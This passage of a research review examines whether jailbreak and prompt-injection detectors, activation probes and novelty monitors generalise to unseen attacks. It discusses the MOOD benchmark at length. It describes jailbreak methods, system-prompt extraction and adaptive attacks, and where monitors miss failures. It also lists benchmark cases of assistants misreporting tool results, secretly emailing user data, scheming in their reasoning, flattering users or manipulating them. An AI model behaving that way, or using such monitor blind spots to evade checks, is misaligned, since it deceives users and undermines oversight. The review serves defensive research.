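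The test prompts may have been new only in form. Obidov and colleagues took their harmful prompts from four standard collections, which cover many of the same subjects, so the experiment provides less evidence of how a model would handle requests on unfamiliar subjects.

Attacks succeeded more often when attackers adapted them to the defence. Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on plain requests only, then let the attacking model refine its prompts using the defended model's answers. The rejection rate for this type of attack fell from 93.8% to 81.5%. The rate was 88.9% for prompts optimised directly against the defence. A familiar strategy that an attacker could adapt therefore got past the defence more often than any of the unseen types in their fixed form.

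### Generalisation or overlap

The highest score on held-out families in recent work comes from a related problem, detecting attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. These attempts are not requests for harmful content, but the test is of the third kind. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three families of extraction attack, tested it on a fourth, and repeated this with each family held out in turn. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms.

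The detector's design suggests why the score is so high. It links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough, and a neural network then classifies the pattern of links. The network receives the strengths of the links but not the words. Attacks in all four families send many related queries, so they produce dense patterns even when their wording differs. A family that looks new to a reader can therefore be almost identical to known ones in the features the classifier uses.

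This is a legitimate approach, because any defence that generalises does so through something the new case shares with the old ones. If extracting a hidden prompt usually takes repeated attempts, a detector of repeated attempts is a sensible defence. But its score estimates only how well it will do on future attacks that also rely on repeated attempts. The score does not cover attacks that succeed with one query. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that these can happen and use a separate detector for them.

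Results elsewhere are much lower. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests a detector that looks for changes in a prompt's predictability from one token to the next. The researchers set its threshold using all attack families but one, then tested it on the remaining one. In their standard setting, the average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.45 and 0.49. A simpler method based on perplexity did about as well. These scores don't necessarily mean that the detector did poorly because the attacks were new, since a detector that is weak on every family would also score low. Separating the two explanations would require its score on familiar families.

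The source of the data can matter as much as the strategy of the attack. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

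Some of the worst results involved no new strategy. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of harmful requests without a jailbreak, but the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when that dataset was held out and only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was held out. On a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the same method caught 98.9% with Llama and none with the small model Qwen 3.5 2B. As in *Rapid Response*, whether the same data were near or far depended on the learner.

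Fomin suspected that the classifiers relied on clues about which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and some datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of those datasets would be enough to classify its prompts correctly. But removing 14 features that seemed to act as such clues barely changed the overall score, and he does not claim that these features cause the drop.

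A test on held-out families can make a defence look worse or better than it is. If every family comes from its own dataset, holding out a family also removes a source, and the defence may fail because of unfamiliar formatting. If one research team generates all the families from the same list of requests, the held-out family shares its subjects and style with the training data, and the score will be too high. This overlap can easily occur even when a defence uses no jailbreaks as references. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses only harmless prompts and known harmful ones, such as those in AdvBench, as references, but the attacks in its tests are all built from AdvBench requests.

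Splitting the data by source can even reverse the usual direction of the test. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and calls a test on five other collections out-of-distribution. Several of the five, including AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mainly of plain requests, so a large part of the test measures whether a classifier trained on disguised requests also recognises plain ones.

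The table compares what the main studies held out, and what training and test data continued to share.

| Study | Held out | Result | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | New prompts from known families | Attack success down 99.6% | Strategy and form |
| Peng and colleagues | Altered versions | Attack success down 93.6% | Strategy |
| Dabas and colleagues | Skills from later papers | Explainability of about 4.3–4.4 | The pipeline that describes the skills |
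| Obidov and colleagues, plain requests only | Eight types of jailbreak | 96.1% rejected | Sources of the requests |
| Nayan and colleagues | One family of four at a time | 99.98% caught | Repeated, similar queries |
| Fomin | One dataset at a time | AUROC of 0.83–0.92 | The type of attack, in some cases |

Overlap between families also depends on the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two families of automated attack on the same 100 harmful requests, with three runs of each. One uses a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and selects prompts, and the other uses a language model to write them. Against a guard model, the genetic search succeeded in 3% of attempts and the language model in about 19%. Against a safeguard that adds a reminder to refuse, the genetic search succeeded in 75% and the language model in 7%.

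The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the language model 24, which could explain the genetic search's success against the reminder. The number of tries can't explain the results for the guard, where the language model did better. The two families also tended to succeed on different requests. Of the 300 attempts against the guard, 55 succeeded only with the language model and 6 only with the genetic search. The correlation between the two sets of successes was 0.066, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an exact match, although such different success rates would lower it in any case.

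Someone who tested only with the genetic search would have concluded that the guard was the safeguard to keep. That might still be the right choice, since the guard stopped about 81% of the other family's attempts. But there was no way to predict the other family's 19% success rate from the genetic search's 3%, and a third family could have a different rate again.

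## Predicting jailbreak success from a model's internal activations

Kang and colleagues found that jailbreaks with quite different wording produce overlapping activations, so a new jailbreak may resemble earlier ones in the way that matters for refusal. A probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) could then learn from old jailbreaks to predict which new ones will succeed. The evidence seems to conflict. A single change to a model's activations can stop many kinds of jailbreak, but probes often fail to predict whether a kind missing from their training data will succeed.

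### Activations and the refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer updates a vector for every token. These vectors are the activations. If $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the vector for the last token of prompt $x$ after layer $l$, then

$$h^{(l)}(x) = h^{(l-1)}(x) + a^{(l)}(x) + m^{(l)}(x)$$

where $a^{(l)}$ brings in information from other tokens and $m^{(l)}$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers usually study the last token, because its vector can draw on the whole prompt.

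Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, estimated this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

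The experiment used 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The score of a prompt $x$ along the direction $r$ is $r \cdot h(x) / \lVert r \rVert$, where $h(x)$ is the model's internal activation for that prompt.

This score does not measure novelty. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 1), so that $r$ is (4, 0). A prompt at (4, 9) is far from both groups but scores 4, like a typical harmful request. A prompt at (1, 1) is much closer to both and scores only 1. If refusal depended on this score alone, the model would refuse the first prompt and might well answer the second.

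Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. These directions differ geometrically, with cosine similarities of typically only 0.4 to 0.6, but steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

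### Known and held-out attacks

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of prediction. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, giving 10,800 prompts including the unaltered requests. They ran these on five open models and had an automated judge label each answer. Between 4.8% and 35.9% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model.

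Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. They used a linear probe and two kinds of small neural network, and balanced the data so that half the prompts were successful. In the first test, the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods. In the second, the researchers held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three kinds of probe.

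| Model | Success rate of the best attack | Probe accuracy, known attacks | Mean probe accuracy, held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | over 90% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | over 60% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The held-out means seem to include one run with nothing held out, so the true figures may be slightly lower. For individual attacks, accuracy often fell below 50%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes could not find.

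The drop may be partly because the probes did well on known attacks by recognising the attack method. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time, another succeeds 10% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that only identifies the method would predict success correctly 90% of the time, but it would be useless on a third method. Testing whether a probe can separate successes from failures within one method would show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising the method.

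The comparison with 50% is also misleading. Each held-out set had 300 prompts, one per request, so it was presumably not balanced. On Llama 3.2 3B, no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time, so a rule that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The probes were right 55% to 64% of the time. They were worse predictors than the 50% baseline suggests, but this doesn't prove that they had learned nothing general. A probe trained on balanced data has a threshold suited to a success rate of about 50%. On a weak attack, it could rank the prompts correctly and still misclassify most of them because that threshold was too low. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have distinguished poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.

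The same point may explain why Ministral was the exception. Kirch and colleagues note that it had no explicit safety fine-tuning, but attacks also succeeded far more often on it, so a probe that predicted too many successes would have made fewer mistakes there.

### What a probe learns from its data

Probes trained to detect harmful requests, rather than successful jailbreaks, can also fail on new data, as Fomin's classifiers did. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on one set of forbidden questions and the Alpaca instructions, flagged 15.2% of AdvBench prompts and 7.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful. For the corresponding probe on the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures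 were 0.4% and 0.5%.

Random guessing would have caught half. The probes had apparently learned a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that led them to misclassify the new data. One likely candidate is sentence form, since the harmful training prompts were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions, like the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues tested how phrasing affects probes. They replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca labelled only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless, compared with 96.0% after they rephrased the same harmless content. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, usually with more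 than 95% accuracy.

A probe uses whatever separates its training examples most easily, and here the phrasing was enough, so these results don't show that the models fail to represent harm. A control in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* illustrates the problem. The paper's middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.792. An earlier-layer probe was better at telling the two harmless collections apart (0.866) than at detecting harm (0.643).

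Some probes work on types of attack they were not trained on. *BASIS* (2026) uses probes to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model is processing. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on one of six types of injection perfectly ranked injected prompts above clean ones on all six. But these probes only detect that an attack is present, and *BASIS* uses a separate probe to predict whether it will work. All six types also place an instruction where there should be none, so a probe can look for that shared feature. Harder material may not have one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that, among probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, no method did best under every change of distribution.

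### A shift that many jailbreaks share

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for similarity by changing the activations. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they averaged the difference between the activations for the same request with and without the jailbreak, using 282 pairs. This average is called a jailbreak vector and represents the type's usual effect on the model.

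In the four models studied most closely, the vectors for different jailbreak types had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66. A vector for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, was clearly less similar to them. This suggests that the jailbreak vectors aren't similar merely because any change to a prompt moves the activations in the same general direction.

Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector. When they subtracted one jailbreak vector from the activations as the model answered, between 0% and 14% of the examples still succeeded on average, depending on the vector and the model. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still succeeded. Even a vector from a near-gibberish jailbreak stopped fluently written jailbreaks.

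The intervention also lowered MMLU scores, by up to 2.8 points for three of the four models and by 16 points for Qwen1.5 14B, the model on which it had stopped almost every jailbreak. Part of the reduction in jailbreaks might therefore come from disturbing the model generally or making it more likely to refuse any request. Disturbance alone does not explain the whole reduction, because the random vectors stopped only about a third of jailbreaks.

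Yu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on three models and selected the prompts that had succeeded. All four kinds moved the activations against the refusal direction, and the alignment was much stronger than with a random direction. To test whether the attacks depended on this shift, they reset the score along the refusal direction to its average for the original, undisguised requests and left the rest of the activation alone. This effectively disabled all four kinds of attack.

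They also trained models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction was suppressed, which forces a model to rely on other signs of harm. This training did not require generating any jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates of the two strongest attacks fell from 27.1% and 29.9% to 13.3% and 11.5%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left them at 28.3% and 29.1%. Many of the remaining failures occurred when an attack made the model reply in another language or in informal dialect, unlike the English prompts that define the direction.

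*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this idea with a defence trained on simulated activations of a jailbroken model, without any examples of jailbreaks. Across three models and six attack families, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. This suggests that training on simulated internal effects of jailbreaks can protect a model against attacks that were not in the training data.

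### Why a common effect doesn't predict success

These interventions test something different from the probes. Yu and colleagues selected successful jailbreaks and looked for what they had in common. If most failed attempts also weakened the refusal signal, that shift would be a poor predictor of success, even though the successful ones shared it. A jailbreak vector also averages the effects of one type of jailbreak, which discards the differences between prompts of that type that work and those that don't.

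Ball and colleagues provide evidence that the size of the shift does not by itself determine whether a jailbreak succeeds. They calculated a direction for harmfulness from pairs of harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words, which largely avoids the phrasing problem that Wang and colleagues found. Successful jailbreaks usually weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, but the types that weakened it most did not succeed most often. Requests for a poem produced some of the largest reductions but succeeded only 30% of the time on Qwen. Giving that model an unscrupulous persona reduced the signal less and succeeded 96% of the time.

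A simple model with invented numbers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a chatbot refuses whenever its harm signal is greater than the pressure on it to comply. A plain request produces a signal of 10 and a pressure of 2, so the chatbot refuses. A poem lowers the signal to 3 but leaves the pressure at 2, so the chatbot still refuses. A persona lowers the signal only to 7 but raises the pressure to 8, so the chatbot complies. Resetting the signal to 10 would make it refuse the persona request too. But a probe that had learned from poems to expect jailbreaks to succeed when the signal is below 2 would wrongly predict that the persona attack would fail.

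Real models are unlikely to be this simple. Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and found that subtracting the remainder still reduced jailbreak success. On Vicuna 13B the reduction was much smaller than before, with about 48% of jailbreaks still working, compared with 2% for the full vectors and 66% for random ones. On MPT 7B, 6.6% still worked, compared with 4.5% for the full vectors. Weakening the harm signal seems to be central in some models, but most of the shared effect in MPT must come from something else.

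A model may also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so one could be active without the other, and proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a broadly consistent result. In its test, attack success did not correlate significantly with the suppression of safety features, but it did correlate with changes in the pathways between input and output (r = 0.461). These changes account for only about a fifth of the variation in attack success, and the reported p-value implies a sample of around 30, so the result is suggestive but does not establish a mechanism.

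Kirch and colleagues' results show the same contrast. When they adjusted activations towards the state that a neural-network probe associated with failed jailbreaks, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8% across the five models, compared with 11.8% after fine-tuning on the same data. The probe had therefore captured something that affects refusal, even though probes of this kind predicted poorly on held-out attacks. A developer might be able to block many jailbreaks through a common mechanism without being able to predict which ones would have succeeded.

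### Counting active features

A probe learns from labelled jailbreaks. A novelty measure could instead learn what normal activations look like and flag anything else, without knowing about attacks at all. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, also presented at ICML, propose a measure of this kind based on a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, much as the jailbreak skill dictionary rewrites an attack as a combination of skills. For an activation $h$,

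$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz$$

where $z$ contains the strength of each feature, most of them zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The researchers expected unfamiliar inputs to activate more features, to be harder to reconstruct, or both. They combined the two signs in an "energy score",

$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2}{e} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $e$ is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples in which feature $i$ is active. A feature active in half of the examples adds nothing to the score, because log 1 is 0. A feature active in 1% of them adds about 4.6 times its strength.

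Researchers can rarely tell what is new to a large model, so Suresh and colleagues first trained a small one only on simple children's stories without typos. They then misspelled some of the words, with one typo in each. When every word had a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. When 20% of the words had typos, the energy score separated that text from clean text with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. At 80%, the energy score separated the two almost perfectly.

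Like the other measures of novelty, the score does not distinguish text in an unusual style from dangerous text. It averaged 528 for the stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half of the words and 600 for Shakespeare. The typos and Shakespeare were both new to the model, but both are harmless.

Suresh and colleagues tested 9,938 adversarial prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% succeeded. They picked the 100 features whose activity at the last token correlated most with success. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these features on average, compared with 5.3 for failed prompts. This gap is partly a result of the selection, because features chosen for their correlation with success will be more active in successful prompts. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features in total, which is better evidence of a difference between the two groups.

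A detector that used only the count of additional features correctly classified 67.8% of the prompts as successes or failures, compared with 54% for always predicting failure. Of 100 such jailbreak prompts, the detector would predict success for about 48, and about 31 of those would succeed. The count helps predict success, but it would be a weak basis for deciding which prompts a model can handle.

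Suresh and colleagues say they did not set out to analyse the differences between harmless and adversarial prompts. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the signal separates harmless but unusual text from unsafe failures, and the scores for poetry and Shakespeare suggest that it would raise many false alarms. A typo and a successful jailbreak may both activate extra features without having the same cause. The typo experiments also counted features over a whole text, while the jailbreak experiments counted them only at the last token. A fair test would compare successful jailbreaks with harmless requests that have the same role-play, length and elaborate instructions. If the harmless requests activated as many features, the count would be measuring style. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds that jailbreaks cause small, localised changes in activations that otherwise look normal,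 which is another reason to doubt a single overall score.

As with the other interventions, changing the activations worked better than predicting from them. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that the features active in successful jailbreaks moved towards their average values in failed ones. On 1,988 prompts kept out of training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and over-refusal went from 3.5% to 3.0%. However, these prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the results don't show whether the fine-tuning would work on a held-out family.

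## A test of novelty detectors on unfamiliar safety failures

Suresh and colleagues' energy score was higher for Shakespeare than for children's stories full of typos, so a developer could hardly block everything that scores high. A novelty detector might still be useful beside a guard model if it flagged the failures that the guard misses. Feng and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the most direct test of the idea so far.

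*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) states the hypothesis behind such detectors, which is that anomalous examples make a network behave in ways that are statistical outliers. It notes that Bai and colleagues had already used outlier detection in 2022 to reject harmful or unusual requests. MOOD tests how much a detector adds when a guard is already in place.

### Failures kept out of the training data

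Most available guard models were trained on such large safety datasets that it is hard to find a failure they have never seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted dataset whose prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. They fine-tuned pretrained models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families to label conversations safe or unsafe. The guards read the assistant's answers as well as the prompts, because a safe answer can follow an unsafe prompt.

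They then collected seven types of failure that this training set lacks:

- Jailbreaks: the assistant answers a request that the user has encoded, padded with irrelevant text or placed in a make-believe setting.
- Missing tools: the assistant misuses its software tools or misreports what they did. In one example, it announces that it has created a playlist after the tool returned an error.
- Hidden tool calls: the assistant does something the user didn't ask for and doesn't mention it, such as emailing out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime.
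- Insecure code: the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- Scheming: the assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user lavishly.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly steers the user into behaviour that will hurt them.

These types are unfamiliar in different ways. A jailbreak puts a known kind of harm into a new form. Insecure code is more like the vase in Plaut's coffee example, because the guard's training data may not establish whether a web application with a security hole counts as "unsafe". Li and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" for cases where a model meets a class that training never included, and a model can't be expected to label such a class correctly.

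To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for conversations that matched a description of each failure type. It found matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of the guard's training conversations, depending on the type, compared with 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations. They attributed most of the training matches to the model's errors. They also compared length and reading difficulty, which overlapped considerably between the training and test data, so neither would reveal the failures.

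The judge may have been more accurate than the paper suggests. The paper's examples of the judge's errors include a "sycophancy" item in which the assistant answers a request for a recipe without any flattery, and a "jailbreak" that is an ordinary question about a credit card dispute. The judge classified neither as fitting its category, which seems correct. There are too few such items to affect the results much.

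### One threshold and one combined score

A guard or detector gives each conversation $x$ a score $S(x)$. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that only a share $\alpha$ of familiar safe conversations score above it, and then measure recall, the share of unsafe conversations that do:

$$P_{\text{familiar, safe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha, \qquad R_\alpha = P_{\text{unsafe}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big)$$

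In the main results $\alpha$ is 0.01. With 1,000 familiar safe conversations, the threshold would sit just below the ten highest scores.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and this test largely does that. A detector gets no credit for detecting a new type of conversation unless it flags the unsafe ones. But the threshold limits false alarms only on familiar conversations, so a detector could flag every harmless conversation of an unfamiliar kind with no change in its recall.

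The two main detectors use measures defined earlier. One is the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's final-layer activations from those for safe training conversations. A weighted sum adds either of them to the guard's score:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

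The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores are much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 5.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, safe | −3 | 60 | 0 | No |
| Familiar, unsafe | 4 | 60 | 7 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar, unsafe | 0 | 110 | 5.5 | Yes |
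| Unfamiliar, safe | −3 | 200 | 7 | Yes |

The guard alone gives the unfamiliar failure a middling score, and adding the distance raises that score above the threshold. Adding the distance raises the score of the harmless conversation in the last row even more.

Feng and colleagues use the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and never tune it on unfamiliar data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a study of detectors for image classifiers, supports this caution. Researchers often fit a combination of detectors on one unfamiliar dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset, so any gain may come from recognising the dataset. But the study found no such inflation from tuning a single constant on either of its benchmarks. Since $\lambda$ is a single constant, the rule in MOOD may be stricter than necessary.

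### What the detectors add

The table gives recall in percent for the guard based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with the detectors.

| Type of failure | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
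| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average, seven unfamiliar types | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include the familiar failures, which the last row excludes.

Novelty can predict the guard's failures, but only coarsely. The guard missed 9% of familiar unsafe conversations and 69% of unfamiliar ones. Although all seven unfamiliar types were almost absent from the training data, the guard missed 17% of the controlling conversations and every case of insecure code.

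When added to the guard, the two detectors caught about one in nine of the unfamiliar failures it had missed. They caught 44% of the missed jailbreaks, but recall stayed near zero for insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception.

Perplexity gives uneven results because it averages over all the tokens in a conversation. Suppose ordinary tokens have a loss (the negative log-probability in the perplexity formula) of 1. In a conversation of 200 tokens, a deceptive tool call might contain five tokens with a loss of 8, which raises the average to only 1.175. Flattery that gives 100 tokens a loss of 2 raises it to 1.5, although no single word is very surprising. Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they looked at individual tokens. In one case, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but only a few tokens have a high loss.

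A developer could get much of the improvement by lowering the guard's threshold. When Feng and colleagues allowed false alarms on 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, the guard's average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, close to the 45.7% that both detectors achieve at 1%. At a stricter limit of 0.5%, the two detectors together added less than two percentage points.

The Mahalanobis result also depends heavily on which activations the detector reads. Feng and colleagues tried six versions, combining activations from either the guard or the original pretrained model with three ways of reducing a conversation to one vector. The version in the table uses the guard's activations at the last token. The other five averaged between 31.9% and 33.4% on the unfamiliar types, barely above the guard alone. The guard learned to classify conversations from the last token, which was a good reason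 to expect that token to work best. But the comparison used MOOD's own test sets, so the figure for the best version is probably somewhat too high.

In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size without them. Feng and colleagues give this as a main argument for using detectors. But adding both detectors to a large guard, Gemma 2 27B, raised average recall by less than half a point. The researchers suspect that this model needed different training settings.

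Two other ways of estimating unfamiliarity did worse. One was an ensemble of five guards, which flags a conversation if any guard gives it a high enough score. The guards nearly always agreed, even when they were wrong. The other asked an instruction-following model how well a conversation complied with a set of written principles, and how certain it was. The model sometimes rated ordinary safe conversations poorly, which forced the threshold so high that the method missed most failures, and at several model sizes it caught none.

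### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To see how the monitors treat harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues also tested them on safe conversations translated into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. The guard alone flagged 0% of these conversations. Adding perplexity raised the rate to about 11%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The threshold had been set on familiar conversations to allow a false-positive rate of 1%.

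The conversations were novel, and the guard already labelled them correctly. They belong in the lower left cell of the table near the start of the report, with the guard's label in place of a model's answer. The two novelty measures gave widely different results for them.

A guard that called every Swahili conversation safe would have a false alarm rate of zero, so a zero rate doesn't prove that this guard understands Swahili conversations. Testing it on unsafe conversations in Swahili would show whether it does, but the MOOD results include no such test.

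Whether 98.4% is tolerable depends on the traffic. A service might have 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are failures spread evenly over MOOD's seven types, 200 are harmless but in a language absent from the training data, and the rest are familiar and safe. The guard alone would catch about 31 of the failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance would raise that to about 38 but also produce about 197 more false alarms, or roughly 28 for each additional failure caught.

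Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define the distance. The false alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, or 38 in 500, and average recall on the failures did not change. A hypothetical calculation shows how so few examples could matter. Suppose 10,000 training vectors have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean in that direction. Their Mahalanobis distance is 10/0.1 = 100. Adding 20 vectors at that position raises the variance to about 0.21 and reduces the distance to about 22.

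Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms of this kind once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. This seems right for a language, which is easy to name and collect examples of. Removing false alarms may be harder for unusual hobbies, file formats or professional jargon, since someone has to notice each group first. Even after the repair, Swahili speakers would have faced more than seven times the intended rate of false alarms.

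Harmful Swahili conversations would presumably lose most of their novelty too, because twenty harmless examples make the whole direction look ordinary. The guard would then have to catch them without help from the novelty detector. A few harmful examples that slipped into the "safe" data could likewise make similar harmful conversations look ordinary.

### Distinctions that training did not need

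Distance from the training data should reveal more of the seven types than it does if they are so unlike that data. To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined the activations of their largest Qwen guard, plotting 200 conversations from each test set along the directions in which the activations vary most. Familiar conversations lay mostly on a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, while tool deception and insecure code fell well away from it.

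Their explanation is that a network can collapse distinctions it didn't need in training, as Li and colleagues' image classifier did with dogs and cats. A guard trained only to separate hostile answers from polite ones needs a feature for hostility, but not one for whether praise is sincere.

Li and colleagues also tested for a separate problem, that the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images might not differ at all. They trained an "oracle" on both kinds of activations together, which no real detector could do, and on the harder datasets even the oracle could not separate them cleanly. In other cases the activations differed in only a few directions, and the rest of the vector obscured the difference. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions varied between unfamiliar datasets, and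 choosing them for one dataset could make the detector worse on others. A developer therefore can't choose them in advance without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

The second problem may account for some of MOOD's results. Feng and colleagues measured distance with last-token activations from the original pretrained model, which should still have any relevant distinctions that guard training erased. Recall was 0.6% on missing tools, 1.8% on hidden tool calls and 0.0% on insecure code, no better than the guard alone. The pretrained model may represent these failures in directions too minor to affect the total distance, or it may not represent them at the last token.

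Feng and colleagues also say that the distance helps most on the types whose activations lie farthest from the safe–unsafe line, which is true of the relative change but nearly the opposite of the order in percentage points. In relative terms, a rise from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code is an infinite improvement. In percentage points, recall for the same Qwen guard rose by 22 on jailbreaks, 19 on scheming and about 6 each on sycophancy and controlling, but by only about 3 on insecure code and missing tools and less than 1 on hidden tool calls. One possible reason is that the guard's scores for these last conversations were so far on the safe side that adding the distance couldn't lift them over the threshold. A larger $\lambda$ would lift more of them, but Feng and colleagues had already set it as high as they could without losing familiar failures.

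### Training on more kinds of failure

A developer could instead train the guard on more kinds of failure and hope it generalises. Production guards are trained on far more kinds than MOOD's guards. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training by adding MOOD's own test sets to the training data.

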